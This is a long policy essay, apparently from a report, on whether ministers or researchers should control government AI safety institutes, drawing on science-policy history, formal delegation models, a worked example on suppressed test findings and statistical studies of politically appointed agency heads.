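Ministers sometimes have good reasons to withhold results. An AI institute that publishes the exact wording that gets past a model's safeguards may help criminals. To keep ministers from withholding results that are merely embarrassing, someone else can remove the hazardous details, and the institute can publish the rest by a fixed date. This would not stop every abuse, since almost any finding about a cyberattack can be called hazardous, but a minister would have to make that case to someone else.

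Another objection to ministerial control is that ministers don't stay in office long. A new government may cancel a programme just before it produces results, and skilled staff will hesitate to join an institute whose purpose could change at the next election. Suppose an institute has used the same method for four years to measure how well successive models can copy themselves to other computers. If a new minister stops the work for two years and then restarts it, the researchers may not be able to tell whether a rise in the results happened gradually or all at once.

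One argument for ministerial control is that elections are supposed to change what governments do, and a research agenda that nobody can alter may continue after it stops being useful. Parliaments can keep some democratic control and some stability by fixing an institute's broad aims and funding for several years, then reviewing them on a known date. The disruption caused by a change of minister is also a weaker objection to ministerial control in AI testing than in particle physics. An institute can examine a new model in weeks, so the change wastes less unfinished work, though it can still drive away people who took years to train.

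### The Haldane principle

In Britain, people often invoke Richard Haldane in this argument. He was the Liberal politician who chaired a committee on the machinery of government in 1918. The historian Peter Hennessy said in *Debate on the Haldane Principle* (2015) that what were essentially fragments of the committee's report had since acquired a "mythical – almost mystical significance".

One of these fragments concerns medical research. According to UKRI's *History of MRC*, Haldane's committee wrote that the health insurance minister relied on the research body "to select the objects upon which they will spend their income". This describes scientific independence in one minister's work with one research body, and the report did not make it a rule for all science. Soft Machines' *The Higher Education and Research Bill, the Haldane principle* explains that the minister who spent the money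 still had to answer to Parliament, with a council of eminent scientists to vouch for the soundness of proposals. Haldane's committee even recommended a ministry for scientific and industrial research. When an MP asked in May 1919 when the government would create one, it replied that it had not decided (Hansard, 1919).

Edgerton found no trace of a "Haldane principle" in science policy before the 1960s. Lord Hailsham, the Conservative who had been in charge of the research councils, used the name in 1964 to attack the new Labour government's Ministry of Technology. In his version, independent councils of "industrialists, scientists and other eminent persons" should manage research instead of a government department. Mark Walport, who was then running UKRI, accepted in *Delivering the lessons of Haldane* (2018) that the 1918 report did not contain the principle, although UKRI's founding law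 names it.

The false history has left the Haldane principle vague, and this vagueness matters more than the error itself. Soft Machines, a blog by a member of one research council's governing board, distinguishes a strong version, in which politicians should not steer science at all, from a weak one, in which they may set strategy while peer review settles individual projects. Recent governments have preferred the weak version. In 2009 Phil Willis, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, went further and called the principle "dead and out of date" (Newman 2009, *Abandon ‘out-of-date’ Haldane principle on research priorities*). He wanted scientists and ministers to debate openly how to balance government policy against curiosity-driven research.

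Parliament wrote the weak version of the Haldane principle into law in 2017. Naomi Weir recounts that the government's first draft of the bill gave ministers power over UKRI's spending without mentioning Haldane, and that the principle was added while the bill was passing through Parliament. Section 103 of the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* defines it as the principle that decisions on individual proposals "are best taken following an evaluation of the quality and likely impact". The definition gives peer review as an example but doesn't require it, and doesn't specify who makes the final decision.

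Ministers must "have regard" to the Haldane principle when they give UKRI money or directions. In British law this generally means they must consider it properly but may depart from it if they have a reason. They can decide how much each research council receives, and UKRI must obey their directions on spending. For example, a minister could direct UKRI to spend £50 million on detecting AI-written computer viruses. If she also named the professor who should receive it, she would be choosing an individual project, and a court might ask whether she had considered the principle at all.

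The same act gives firmer protection to the block grants that universities receive through Research England, a part of UKRI. It prohibits ministers from setting conditions on that money that refer to particular programmes of research or to the criteria for choosing academic staff, rather than just giving them something to consider. Neither protection covers UK AISI, which sits inside a government department.

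Even in Haldane's own terms, UK AISI might not qualify for autonomy from ministers. David Kernohan (2018), an editor at the higher education site Wonkhe, says the 1918 scheme let departments commission research for their own policies and left general research to an autonomous council. UK AISI tests models to inform ministers about their risks, which sounds like departmental research, but it also runs long studies of why language models deceive people, which sound like general research.

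### Truman's veto

American politicians fought over who should appoint the director of the National Science Foundation. President Harry Truman had repeatedly asked for such a foundation, but he refused to sign the bill Congress passed in 1947 to create it.

The bill would have given the foundation's powers to 24 part-time members, whom the president would appoint with the Senate's consent. They could meet as rarely as once a year, and would choose nine of the members to form an executive committee, which would have to meet only six times a year. This committee would normally appoint the director and supervise the work. Truman objected that the foundation would be "divorced from control by the people" (Truman Library, 1947). The Constitution made him responsible for carrying out the law, but two layers of part-time boards would stand between him and the director.

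He also worried about conflicts of interest. Most members would work for universities and other organisations that could apply for the foundation's grants, so even honest decisions would look like favouritism. He wrote that eminent scientists could still advise, but full-time officials should take responsibility.

A simpler way to deal with the conflict is to make members leave the room when their own university's application comes up. This helps with single grants, but it helps less when the whole board comes from research universities and has to decide how much funding those universities should get. The problem is sharper in AI, because many of the people best able to judge an AI model have worked, or may want to work, for the companies that build such models.

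Vannevar Bush, an engineer who had directed much of America's wartime research, was the leading advocate of a foundation run by scientists. He was less hostile to politics than his reputation suggests. According to JSTOR Daily's *Science in War, Science in Peace*, he told Congress in 1947 that the foundation should be "fully responsible to the people", meaning responsible to Congress. Truman and Bush thus agreed that scientists should answer to elected politicians, but disagreed about which politicians and how directly.

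Under the law that Truman signed on 10 May 1950, the president appointed the foundation's director with the Senate's consent, after giving its board a chance to recommend someone. The board kept its power over policy and had to approve grants. In his signing statement, published by the Truman Library (1950), Truman said the disagreement had always been about the means, not the objective. The first budget was $225,000, according to the National Science Foundation.

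Presidents gained the power to appoint the foundation's leader, while scientists kept much of their influence over what it funded. The arrangement lasted 75 years, which suggests that a politically appointed leader and peer-reviewed research can coexist. It also depended on presidents' willingness to leave the board alone, as the board's dismissal in April 2026 showed.

### Rothschild's customers

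In November 1971 the British government published a report by Victor Rothschild, a zoologist and former head of research at Shell who ran the Cabinet Office's policy unit. He accepted scientists' freedom in basic research, but for applied research, which aims at a practical result, he proposed what he called the customer-contractor principle. The Spectator (1971), which opposed applying the principle everywhere, stated it as "the customer says what he wants; the contractor does it (if he can)". Government departments would be the customers, and the research councils could be contractors.

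Rothschild wanted to move part of three research councils' budgets to the departments, which could then buy the work they needed. Each department would have a chief scientist to help it choose what to buy. Parker (2016) writes in *The Rothschild report (1971) and the purpose of government-funded R&D* that the plan was also meant to help departments understand research results by having them manage the research.

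Scientists reacted angrily to the proposals. *The Times* printed more than 120 letters about them, and of the more than 400 formal responses, 58% opposed them and 26% supported them (Davies 2018, *Rothschild reversed*). Some doubted that there was a problem to solve. When an MP asked Margaret Thatcher, then the education secretary, how often in five years the Medical Research Council had refused a project that the health department requested, she replied, "None, Sir" (Hansard 1971).

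The government went ahead in 1972. The Agricultural Research Council was to lose £10 million, or 53% of its budget, and the Medical Research Council £5.5 million, just under a quarter of its budget. The understanding was that departments would spend the money on work from the same councils. Scientists would get most of it back, but would first have to agree with a department on what it was for.

The customer-contractor system never worked as intended in medicine. The health department's chief scientist at first had no executive authority and relied on outside advisers, some of whom were also paid to do the research. In 1979 a parliamentary committee found that the department had largely let the Medical Research Council define the aims of the research the department was supposed to commission. The Treasury wanted ministers to take firmer control, but ministers chose instead to end the arrangement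 for biomedical research, and £13.9 million went back to the science budget in April 1981. Other departments kept the system and insisted that medicine was a special case.

Officials said at the time that biomedical research was unusually difficult to commission and that the council was better at choosing it. Davies finds some truth in this but isn't fully persuaded, because the policy also had early problems in agriculture and the environment, and nobody reversed it there. He gives more weight to the role of senior doctors inside government, who sided with the council and left it in control in practice.

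Both explanations suggest that controlling the money is not enough to control the research. A department that can't judge research must take advice from people who can, and those advisers may well want the work for themselves. A minister who wants to direct UK AISI has the same problem the health department had, because the government's best AI experts work at the institute.

### Lysenko

The career of the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko shows how destructive political control of science can be. Lysenko held that plants could pass on traits they had acquired from their surroundings, and he rejected the genetics that most biologists accepted. He promised to improve farming quickly, which appealed to a government short of food. He became president of the Soviet agricultural academy in 1938. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, opposed him. The secret police arrested Vavilov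 in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943.

In August 1948 Lysenko told the academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report on biology. Kirill Rossianov showed in *Editing Nature* (1993) that Stalin had corrected the text himself. After Lysenko's announcement, institutes dismissed geneticists and universities stopped teaching genetics. The field recovered properly only after Nikita Khrushchev, who had protected Lysenko, fell from power in 1964.

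Polanyi had this history in mind when he wrote, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." The first claim is plainly true, but Lysenko's case doesn't prove the second, because the Soviet government controlled far more than the aims of research. It decided which theory of heredity was correct, imprisoned people who disagreed, and left dissenters no other employer in the country. In 1949, a year after the academy's meeting, physicists under the same dictator tested an atomic bomb. The government had set their aim, but it needed the bomb to work, so it had a strong reason to let them get the physics right.

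Lysenko was himself a working researcher who headed an academy, so rules reserving such posts for scientists would not have excluded him. He rose by telling politicians what they hoped to hear, and that can happen in a democracy without any arrests. A director who assures ministers that safety will never hold back growth may get a larger budget than one who has doubts. Democracies do have independent courts, universities and newspapers, which make such mistakes much easier to expose and correct.

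### Aims, methods and conclusions

The arguments for control are strongest when they concern broad aims. Taxpayers may reasonably want a say in whether an institute studies cyberattacks or job losses, but they gain nothing if a minister alters its findings. Kitcher's citizens might rule out a method because it is cruel or dangerous, but not because it gives an awkward answer, and Bernal's planner needs accurate results at least as much as anyone else. Sarewitz gives a reason to check researchers' methods, though a second laboratory could do this much better than a minister by repeating the test.

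Polanyi's argument is weaker when a government already knows what it wants to find out, as with radar. It still mostly holds for the choice of methods, because the researcher, not the minister, sees what the last test has made worth trying. The fear that findings will be suppressed concerns only conclusions and their publication, so letting ministers choose the aims doesn't weaken it.

A sensible division therefore lets ministers set the broad aims and leaves the methods and conclusions to researchers. This is close to the weak version of the Haldane principle, but ministers can still use aims to control conclusions, for instance by telling an institute to test only foreign models. Soft Machines is more critical of orders like this, in which a government decides that no one should study a whole area, than of a government choosing a favoured project. In one such choice, the government decided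 that Britain should have a centre for graphene, a form of carbon, and that it should be in Manchester. This broke even the weak principle, but Manchester would almost certainly have won an open competition, because it had the scientists who had won a Nobel Prize for their work on graphene.

A minister's aim for research is safer when it is broad and researchers can add to it. A minister can tell an institute to put cyberattacks first and still let it spend a fifth of its time on other dangers it chooses. The minister gives up a little control over the budget, but the researchers may discover something alarming, for example about biological weapons, that the official plan would have missed.

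### Testing products for a government

In two respects, a testing institute is closer to Rothschild's applied research than to a university physics department, which gives ministers a better claim to set its aims. First, a team that tests a model before release usually starts with a specific question and a deadline, whereas Polanyi's scientists look for questions that nobody has asked yet. The team might have until the end of the month to find out whether the model can help an amateur attack a power station. Second, the government is a natural customer for the results, since it may have to warn the power company.

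Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued for this sort of public body in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They wrote that governments struggle to keep up with AI and should therefore invest in their own means of measuring what AI systems can do and how they affect society. After studying nine auditing systems in other industries, Merlin Stein and colleagues recommended in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) that public bodies be directly involved in auditing the AI models that matter most for safety, because the information is sensitive and companies' claims are expensive to verify. This might take hundreds of staff in a large jurisdiction.

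These are good reasons for the state to do the testing, but they don't show that a minister should supervise it. A public body with its own board can also keep secrets and employ hundreds of people. The argument for ministerial supervision is that ministers need quick answers and are responsible for acting on them. That argument is weaker when the minister is also courting the company whose product is being tested.

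Testing also depends much more on secrecy than Polanyi's science did. His jigsaw works because every helper can see the pieces already in place, while an institute that examines an unreleased model may have to hide its results from outside researchers, who then can't build on the work or notice mistakes in it. This makes self-governance by a wider scientific community hard to arrange, and an institute may need a small group of cleared outside experts to check its work instead.

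The methods, at least, still need scientists' judgement. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, argued in *We Need a Science of Evals* (2024) that the field was too immature to support confident decisions about high-stakes risks. A model that fails a task on its first attempt may succeed on its fiftieth, or after someone gives it better software tools. A minister who allows the team two days instead of two weeks may therefore cause it to miss a dangerous capability, without asking for a reassuring result. Car safety engineers have long agreed on crash-test speeds, so a manager has less room to influence the outcome through the timetable.

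AI safety institutes do more than test products. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest, describes safety evaluations as central to the British, American and Japanese institutes' work, but also lists research, standards and cooperation with others as core functions. Some critics cited in the paper thought the institutes were too specialised, or redundant given existing bodies.

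A government could apply different rules to testing and research funding within one institute. Ministers might choose which urgent risks the testing team examines first, while a panel of researchers awards grants for longer studies. The same director would still oversee both, so whoever appoints the director would influence both.

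## Formal models of loyalty, expertise and credible findings

A minister who appoints the head of a testing institute may have to choose between a candidate who shares her aims and one who knows more about AI. Economists and political scientists have studied such choices with formal models, in which they assume what each person wants and knows and derive mathematically what each would do. A model can show how much an argument depends on each assumption, but it is not evidence of how real ministers behave. Most of the models below were developed with companies, legislatures and financial advisers in mind.

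### Deciding alone, taking advice or handing over

Imagine that a government can delay the release of a new AI model by anywhere from 0 (no delay) to 1 (a year), and that the right delay depends on how dangerous the model is. The minister knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely to be right. Her expert knows the right value but is more cautious than she is, and always wants a delay 0.1 (about five weeks) longer than that value. The minister's loss is the square of the error, so an error of 0.2 is four times as bad for her as an error of 0.1.

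If she decides alone, her best choice is 0.5. Her error can then be as large as 0.5, and her average squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083.

She can do better by asking the expert, but she can't take a precise answer literally. If she did, the expert would add 0.1 to the truth. She would learn to subtract it, the expert would add more, and the exact figures would soon carry no information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, such an expert reveals only which of several ranges contains the truth.

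In this example, each range must be 0.4 wider than the one below it, which is four times the disagreement. Three ranges won't fit, because even if the first had almost no width, the other two would need 0.4 and 0.8, more than 1 in total. Two ranges fit if their widths are 0.3 and 0.7. When the expert reports "low", the minister chooses the middle of the lower range, 0.15, and when the expert reports "high", she chooses 0.65. The expert has no reason to lie, because if the right delay is exactly 0.3, the expert wants 0.4, which is equally far from both of the minister's choices. If the right delay is below 0.3, the expert prefers the minister's lower choice, and if it is above 0.3, the higher one.

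The average squared error within a range is its width squared, divided by 12. The chance that the truth falls in a range equals its width, so the overall average squared error is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031.

The minister could instead let the expert decide. The delay would then always be 0.1 too long for her, for a loss of 0.1², or 0.010. That is about a third of her loss after advice, because a small error every time produces a smaller average loss than the occasional large errors that vague advice causes. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, proved more generally that someone in the minister's position should delegate to a better informed agent unless their disagreement is large relative to her uncertainty.

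The minister can do slightly better still by setting a ceiling in advance and letting the expert choose any delay up to it. The next table shows her average loss as the disagreement grows, using formulas from Ottaviani's *The Economics of Advice* (2000). The last column applies this ceiling, which is 0.9 when the disagreement is 0.1.

| Disagreement | Decides alone | Takes advice | Delegates fully | Delegates with a ceiling |
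|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

Dessein found that keeping a veto usually makes the person in charge worse off, unless the disagreement is extreme. If a minister can reject each proposal, the expert has a reason to propose what she will accept, which brings back some of the problems of strategic advice. A ceiling that she sets beforehand, by contrast, leaves him free to use everything he knows below it.

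### When the minister should keep control

Full delegation loses its advantage as the disagreement grows, but delegation with a ceiling has the lowest loss in every row of the table. When the disagreement exceeds 0.25, the expert's advice is worthless to the minister, though she would still rather let him decide than guess. Above about 0.289, the square root of 1/12, full delegation gives her a larger loss than guessing. With a ceiling, delegation is worthwhile up to a disagreement of 0.5.

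Advice can also beat delegation when the disagreement is small, if the minister doesn't know which way her expert leans. Ottaviani considers an expert who is equally likely to want 0.1 too much or 0.1 too little. When this expert recommends 0.5, the truth is either 0.4 or 0.6, so the minister can do no better than accept 0.5. Near the ends of the scale she can correct the advice a little, so her average loss is about 0.009, against 0.010 if she delegates fully. This model may describe an AI institute better than the standard case. A researcher might exaggerate a danger because she has spent years worrying about it, or play it down because she hopes to work for the developer.

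How advice reaches the minister also matters. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a junior official reports through a senior official who has the opposite bias. The senior official's filtering makes the junior more willing to tell the truth, and for some levels of disagreement the minister then does better by listening to advice than by delegating the decision.

People also give more honest advice than the standard theory predicts. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which a worker knew which of four situations had arisen and a manager didn't. In three of them, both preferred the same project. In the fourth, the manager's favourite paid her 120 and the worker 10, and the worker's favourite paid the reverse. The manager could ask for advice or let the worker choose, and could rule out some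 projects first. In theory, a manager who delegates should leave the worker a free choice only if the chance of the fourth situation is below 30%.

Managers restricted workers more when conflict became more likely, but their choice between delegating and taking advice showed no significant steady relationship with the chance of conflict. Workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the managers' and distorted it mainly when those interests clashed. A minister may therefore learn more from a cautious adviser than the 0.031 in the standard example suggests, though a laboratory game leaves out the careers and reputations that affect what real officials tell her.

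The largest difference between these models and most AI safety institutes is that the institutes don't decide when a product goes on sale. A minister can hand over only the choice of what to test, how to test it and what to publish. The experts usually know more than the minister about those choices, as the models assume. But they never know the exact answer, because tests miss things, and the minister can't check afterwards how far their choices were from the best ones.

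### Choosing a loyal or an expert director

Political scientists call the usual advice to ministers the ally principle. *Delegating to Enemies* (Gersen and Vermeule, 2012) defines it as the idea that, all else equal, people delegate more to agents who share their preferences. But candidates are rarely equal in other respects, and the most loyal one may know much less about AI than the others.

Ottaviani's model can also be used to calculate the loss from that ignorance. Suppose an appointee reads the evidence correctly with probability *t* and otherwise gets a random answer, without knowing which has happened. If the appointee sensibly allows for this and then decides, the minister's average loss is (1 − *t*²)/12 + *b*², where *b* is the disagreement between minister and appointee. The first term is the loss from ignorance and the second is the loss from disagreement.

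An expert who is always right but wants 0.1 more than the minister does leaves her with a loss of 0.010, as before. A perfectly loyal appointee who reads the evidence correctly half the time leaves her with a loss of about 0.063, six times as large. To match the expert, the loyalist would have to read the evidence correctly about 94% of the time. If the expert wanted 0.2 more than the minister, 72% would be enough. The case for appointing a loyalist therefore depends on how far apart the minister and the experts really are, and a minister who thinks most AI researchers are alarmists will think the gap is large. Measuring how political appointees perform in practice requires statistical studies.

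The ally principle can also fail when the candidates are equally able. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, argued that delegation research had rarely gone beyond a set of standard assumptions, which limited what it could explain. One such assumption is that an official who knows the facts can produce exactly the result she intends. The ally principle holds in models that assume this, but it may not hold when officials are unsure what effects their decisions will have. A test director often can't predict those effects, because a developer may respond to a bad result by fixing the model, disputing the test or refusing access next time.

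Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, replaced the continuous scale with a limited number of possible situations, much as an institute might sort AI models into four levels of risk. The ally principle then failed for small changes in disagreement, and at intermediate levels of disagreement the person in charge preferred to appoint an amateur rather than an expert.

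In some formal models where research takes effort, a minister gains more by appointing a director who disagrees with her a little than by appointing a fully loyal one. If the minister expects an AI model to be safe, a director who shares her view may run the tests that are likely to confirm it and then stop, while a slightly more suspicious director would keep looking.

Gersen and Vermeule point to many real cases in which the ally principle fails. Credibility plausibly explains some of them, since voters may trust a clean report from a known critic of the government more than the same report from the minister's friend.

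All these losses are measured against what the minister wants, not what the public needs. If the public needed delays 0.1 longer than the minister wants, the cautious expert would choose the right delay for the public every time, and a perfectly informed loyalist would always choose one that was too short. The models help a minister decide whom to appoint, but they don't show that she should make the appointment.

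### Why an official would learn the job

The models so far assume that the expert already knows the answer. In *Slackers and Zealots*, Gailmard and Patty (2007) asked why an official would become an expert at all. In their model, some officials are "slackers", who care only about pay, and others are "zealots", who also care about policy. New officials decide whether to put in the effort to learn the details of the job, and later whether to stay or take a better-paid job elsewhere. A legislature observes which officials learn and decides how much freedom to give them.

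Slackers never learn, because they plan to leave and the knowledge is worth nothing to them in their next job. Zealots may learn, but only if they expect to keep their posts and to have enough freedom to use what they know. In a simplified example, suppose that learning takes an official 10 units of effort, that using the knowledge is worth 7 to her in each of two periods, and that staying for the second means giving up 2 in pay. If she is sure to keep her job, she gains 7 + 5 = 12, which is more than 10. With only a 50% chance of keeping it, she expects 7 + 2.5 = 9.5, so she doesn't learn. She needs a chance above 60%. If the legislature gives her no freedom to act on what she knows, she loses the 7 in each period and won't learn even if her job is secure for life.

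The House bill on the US centre would give the director considerable freedom but no job security, which is only half of this bargain. UK AISI's 24-month appointments also offer little job security, however much freedom their holders have.

In Gailmard and Patty's model, the experts are zealots who use their freedom to move policy towards what they want. Gailmard and Patty call this "politicized competence". The alternative is a service of clerks who learn little and soon leave. A legislature gets experts who faithfully carry out its wishes only if the zealots happen to share them. For an AI institute, this means that secure jobs and wide discretion may attract people who care a great deal about AI risk, and ministers who dislike those people's views will see the result as bias.

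The argument also assumes that at least some of the expertise loses its value outside government, but much of what an AI tester knows is useful elsewhere. An engineer who learns how to break a model's safeguards can take that skill to a job with a developer, so she has a reason to acquire it even on a short contract. Job security probably matters more for knowledge that is useful mainly inside government, such as how to combine test results with secret intelligence or get a ministry to act on a warning.

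A related problem is that politicians can't make a binding promise not to meddle. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) found that well-designed wages and promotion standards can partly make up for this and still encourage committed officials to learn. But the right design depends heavily on whether the skills have value in the private sector. Rules that suit a tax office could therefore be wrong for an institute that competes with AI companies for staff.

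### What the public can learn from silence

A testing institute's findings are useful to the public only if people can believe them. The next example uses invented numbers to show how suppressing bad findings affects that belief.

In a hypothetical example, an institute tests 1,000 new AI models, of which 200 (20%) are dangerous. Its test catches 80% of the dangerous models and never gives a false alarm, so it finds 160 and misses 40. The institute publishes a warning for each dangerous model it finds, unless the government suppresses the finding, and otherwise says nothing. The public knows all of this, including how many findings the government suppresses, but doesn't know which ones.

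| Bad findings suppressed | Warnings published | Models with no warning | Dangerous models among them | Chance that a model with no warning is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 840 | 40 | 4.8% |
| Half | 80 | 920 | 120 | 13% |
| All | 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

If the government suppresses no findings, silence lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 4.8%, which would reassure a hospital about to buy it. If the government suppresses every bad finding, the probability stays at 20%, the same as before testing. The public then learns nothing from silence, even though the tests are just as good. The reported halt in American publication in June 2026 would likewise mean that anyone who relied only on the centre's reports could learn nothing from its silence.

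Suppressing some warnings does not affect the credibility of those that are published, because the test gives no false alarms and each warning still means certain danger. But the government loses the ability to reassure people, which a minister who wants the public to adopt AI might value most.

An honest government can lose it too. If people think ministers are equally likely to suppress every bad finding or none, they should put the chance of danger after silence at 13%, the same as if ministers suppressed half. A minister who would never hide anything therefore has a reason to give up the power to do so, because her good intentions are private and don't change the public's estimate.

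*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models in which a speaker may say anything, as in the delay example, from models in which the speaker can withhold information but can't lie. The second kind suits an institute whose results other laboratories can check. It also suggests requiring the institute to publish a list of every model it tests. If the institute also publishes its clean results, people will notice when a result is missing and suspect the worst, so withholding a bad result achieves little. This remedy fails if the government can keep the test secret, because nobody then knows that a result is missing.

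The example assumes that the institute can test every model, but under voluntary agreements developers control access. Suppose the government suppresses nothing, but developers withhold 100 of the 200 dangerous models and no safe ones, and the public can't tell which models the institute tested. The institute then issues 80 warnings, and a model without one has a 13% chance of being dangerous, the same as when ministers hid half the findings. This case overstates the effect, because real developers don't know exactly which of their models are dangerous. Publishing a list of tested models would also help here, since buyers could treat untested models with more suspicion.

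Withholding half the warnings weakens silence as evidence that a model is safe by the same amount, whether security officials do it because the details would help attackers or a minister does it to avoid embarrassment. The institute can avoid most of this loss by publishing its verdict without the hazardous details, but sometimes the verdict alone is dangerous because it shows criminals which model to try. Delaying the warning until the developer has fixed the fault would protect people from those criminals, but in the meantime buyers would take the silence as reassurance.

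## Statistical studies of politically appointed leaders

Political scientists and economists have tried to measure how often political appointees know less about the job than the experts they displace, and how much worse their organisations perform, which the formal models can't show. These studies cover government programmes, colonies, schools and universities, so their results are only indirect evidence about AI safety institutes.

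The effect of a political appointment is difficult to measure because the appointment usually changes several things at once. Suppose a minister replaces the head of a laboratory, a chemist with fifteen years there, with a former campaign manager. The new head expects to leave after the next election, and the minister can dismiss him at any time. If the laboratory's work gets worse, the cause might be the minister's role in the choice, the new head's ignorance of chemistry, his short stay or his fear of dismissal. Each cause has a different remedy. For example, requiring the head to be a chemist would address the ignorance, but a chemist could still fear dismissal.

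### Appointees and career managers in American programmes

The best-known evidence uses scores that George W. Bush's administration gave to almost every US federal programme between 2002 and 2008. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget, devised a questionnaire called the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART). OMB examiners and agency staff together answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each programme, and OMB converted the answers into a score from 0 to 100. Results counted for 50% of the score, purpose and design for 20%, management for 20%, and planning for 10%.

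Lewis (2007), in *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, compared the scores of 614 programmes under 245 bureau chiefs, some politically appointed and others from the career civil service. Programmes under career managers averaged about 70 points, those under Senate-confirmed appointees about 64, and those under other appointees about 59. Appointees tended to run larger bureaus and more expensive programmes, so Lewis adjusted for each programme's type and budget and for the politics when it was created. That left a gap of 5 to 6 points between appointees and career managers, roughly the distance from the 90th percentile to the 95th. Given the margin of error, the true gap could plausibly be from 1 to 10 points.

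OMB also gave each programme an overall verdict, such as "effective" or "ineffective". After his adjustments, Lewis found no clear difference in these verdicts between programmes run by appointees and those run by career managers. He preferred the scores because they held more information and were harder to manipulate.

*The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (Gallo and Lewis, 2012) extended the comparison to 1,016 programmes and looked at appointees' previous work. Appointees in general scored 5 to 7 points below career managers. Those who had worked for the president's campaign or party scored a further 9 to 13 points lower.

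This second gap is large, but it is based on only sixteen managers, who together ran 84 programmes. When Gallo and Lewis allowed for differences between government departments, it shrank to between 4 and 6 points and was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. When they used a broader definition that covered any link to the campaign reported in newspapers, the gap almost disappeared, but it rose to about 8 points when they left out programmes listed under cabinet secretaries, who rarely run a programme day to day.

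Comparisons of leaders' performance need to account for their departments because presidents don't assign jobs at random. Hollibaugh, Horton and Lewis (2014) found that Barack Obama was more likely to put people he had chosen for political reasons in agencies outside his agenda, and in posts where one person's contribution would be less noticeable. An agency the president neglects might do badly under any leader. Gallo and Lewis argue that a president was unlikely to have picked campaign appointees for the hardest jobs, because they had weaker credentials than other appointees. But neglect can make an agency difficult to work in even if nobody intended that.

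### Whether the grades were political

OMB is part of the president's office, and it was grading programmes run by people the president had chosen. Lewis argued that any bias would therefore favour the appointees, so the scores would overstate their performance.

That is plausible if examiners wanted to flatter the president's appointees, but they may also have disliked certain policies. In Lewis's data, programmes created under Democratic presidents scored about 3.5 points lower than those created under Republicans. Gallo and Lewis found that programmes in liberal agencies, such as the Department of Education, scored 4 to 8 points below those in conservative ones, such as the Treasury. The conservative agencies may have been better run. Grades given under a Democratic president would have helped to settle whether they were, but Obama abandoned the system. Both studies adjusted for these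 political differences as well as they could.

Career officials who took part in the grading also had doubts about it. In a survey that Gallo and Lewis used, only about 18% said the scores generally or almost always reflected real differences between their agency's programmes, while 37% said they rarely or never did. Gallo and Lewis repeated their analysis using only the agencies where more than half of these officials thought the scores reflected real differences at least sometimes. The gaps remained, though "sometimes" is a low standard for a measure of performance.

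### Why appointees scored lower

Lewis thought experience explained much of the gap. Chiefs who had already worked in their bureau scored 4 to 6 points higher than those who had not, and an extra ten months in the job was associated with another 2 to 2.5 points. Business experience and higher degrees, which appointees were more likely to have, made no clear difference.

The larger study, by Gallo and Lewis, only partly supported this explanation. It found no clear benefit from earlier work in the bureau, and an extra year in the job added only 0.6 or 0.7 points. The evidence that appointees score lower is stronger than the evidence about why.

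Lewis also found that programmes under chiefs with fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher than others, about twice the gap between appointees and career managers. But only 7% of the programmes had such chiefs, so this is weaker evidence for giving an institute's director a fixed term than the size of the gap suggests. In the larger study the advantage fell to about 5 points, and it disappeared in the agencies whose scores career officials trusted most. Fixed terms also do not necessarily prevent dismissal in the United States, where the members of the National Science Board were dismissed in 2026 despite having them.

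Research and development programmes scored higher than any other type in Lewis's data. He suggested that politicians interfere less with research because they find it hard to follow. Some of an AI institute's work, such as long studies of how models represent information, may be protected for the same reason. A minister would much more easily understand a finding that a famous company's chatbot helps people make poison, and so might be more likely to interfere.

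### Posts without a confirmed leader

An American agency can also spend months or years without a permanent head. The post counts as vacant until the Senate confirms someone, even though an acting official usually does the job. *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* (Piper and Lewis, 2022) uses a 2020 survey in which senior federal officials rated their own agency from 1 to 5. It compares the average ratings of 76 agencies with the number of months each had lacked a confirmed head since Donald Trump took office in January 2017.

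Each year without a confirmed head was associated with a rating 0.07 to 0.13 lower. Agencies that had lacked one for three or four years were rated about one standard deviation below agencies that had one throughout. Two-thirds of agencies usually fall within one standard deviation of the average rating.

Turnover, the number of times the leader changed, had no clear effect. An agency can have high turnover but little vacancy (time without a confirmed leader), or the reverse, though people often confuse the two. During Trump's first term, the Department of Veterans Affairs had four confirmed or acting secretaries, but the post was vacant for only about four months. The workplace safety agency had one leader for the whole term, and she was never confirmed.

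Only 9.1% of the officials who received the survey completed it, and those who did were judging their own workplaces. Poor performance might also cause vacancies, if badly run agencies struggle to attract leaders. Piper and Lewis adjusted for how skilled each agency's staff had seemed under the previous president. They also calculated that the effect would no longer be statistically significant if a factor they had missed explained just over 5% of the remaining variation in both vacancies and performance.

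Richardson, Piper and Lewis (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance*, compared 125 agencies. To avoid relying on self-assessment, they used ratings from officials in other agencies, most of whom had worked with the agency they rated. A vacancy that had lasted the 42 months since Trump took office was associated with a rating about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower. Republican and Democratic officials broadly agreed about which agencies performed well, and the association was slightly stronger without the agencies they disagreed about.

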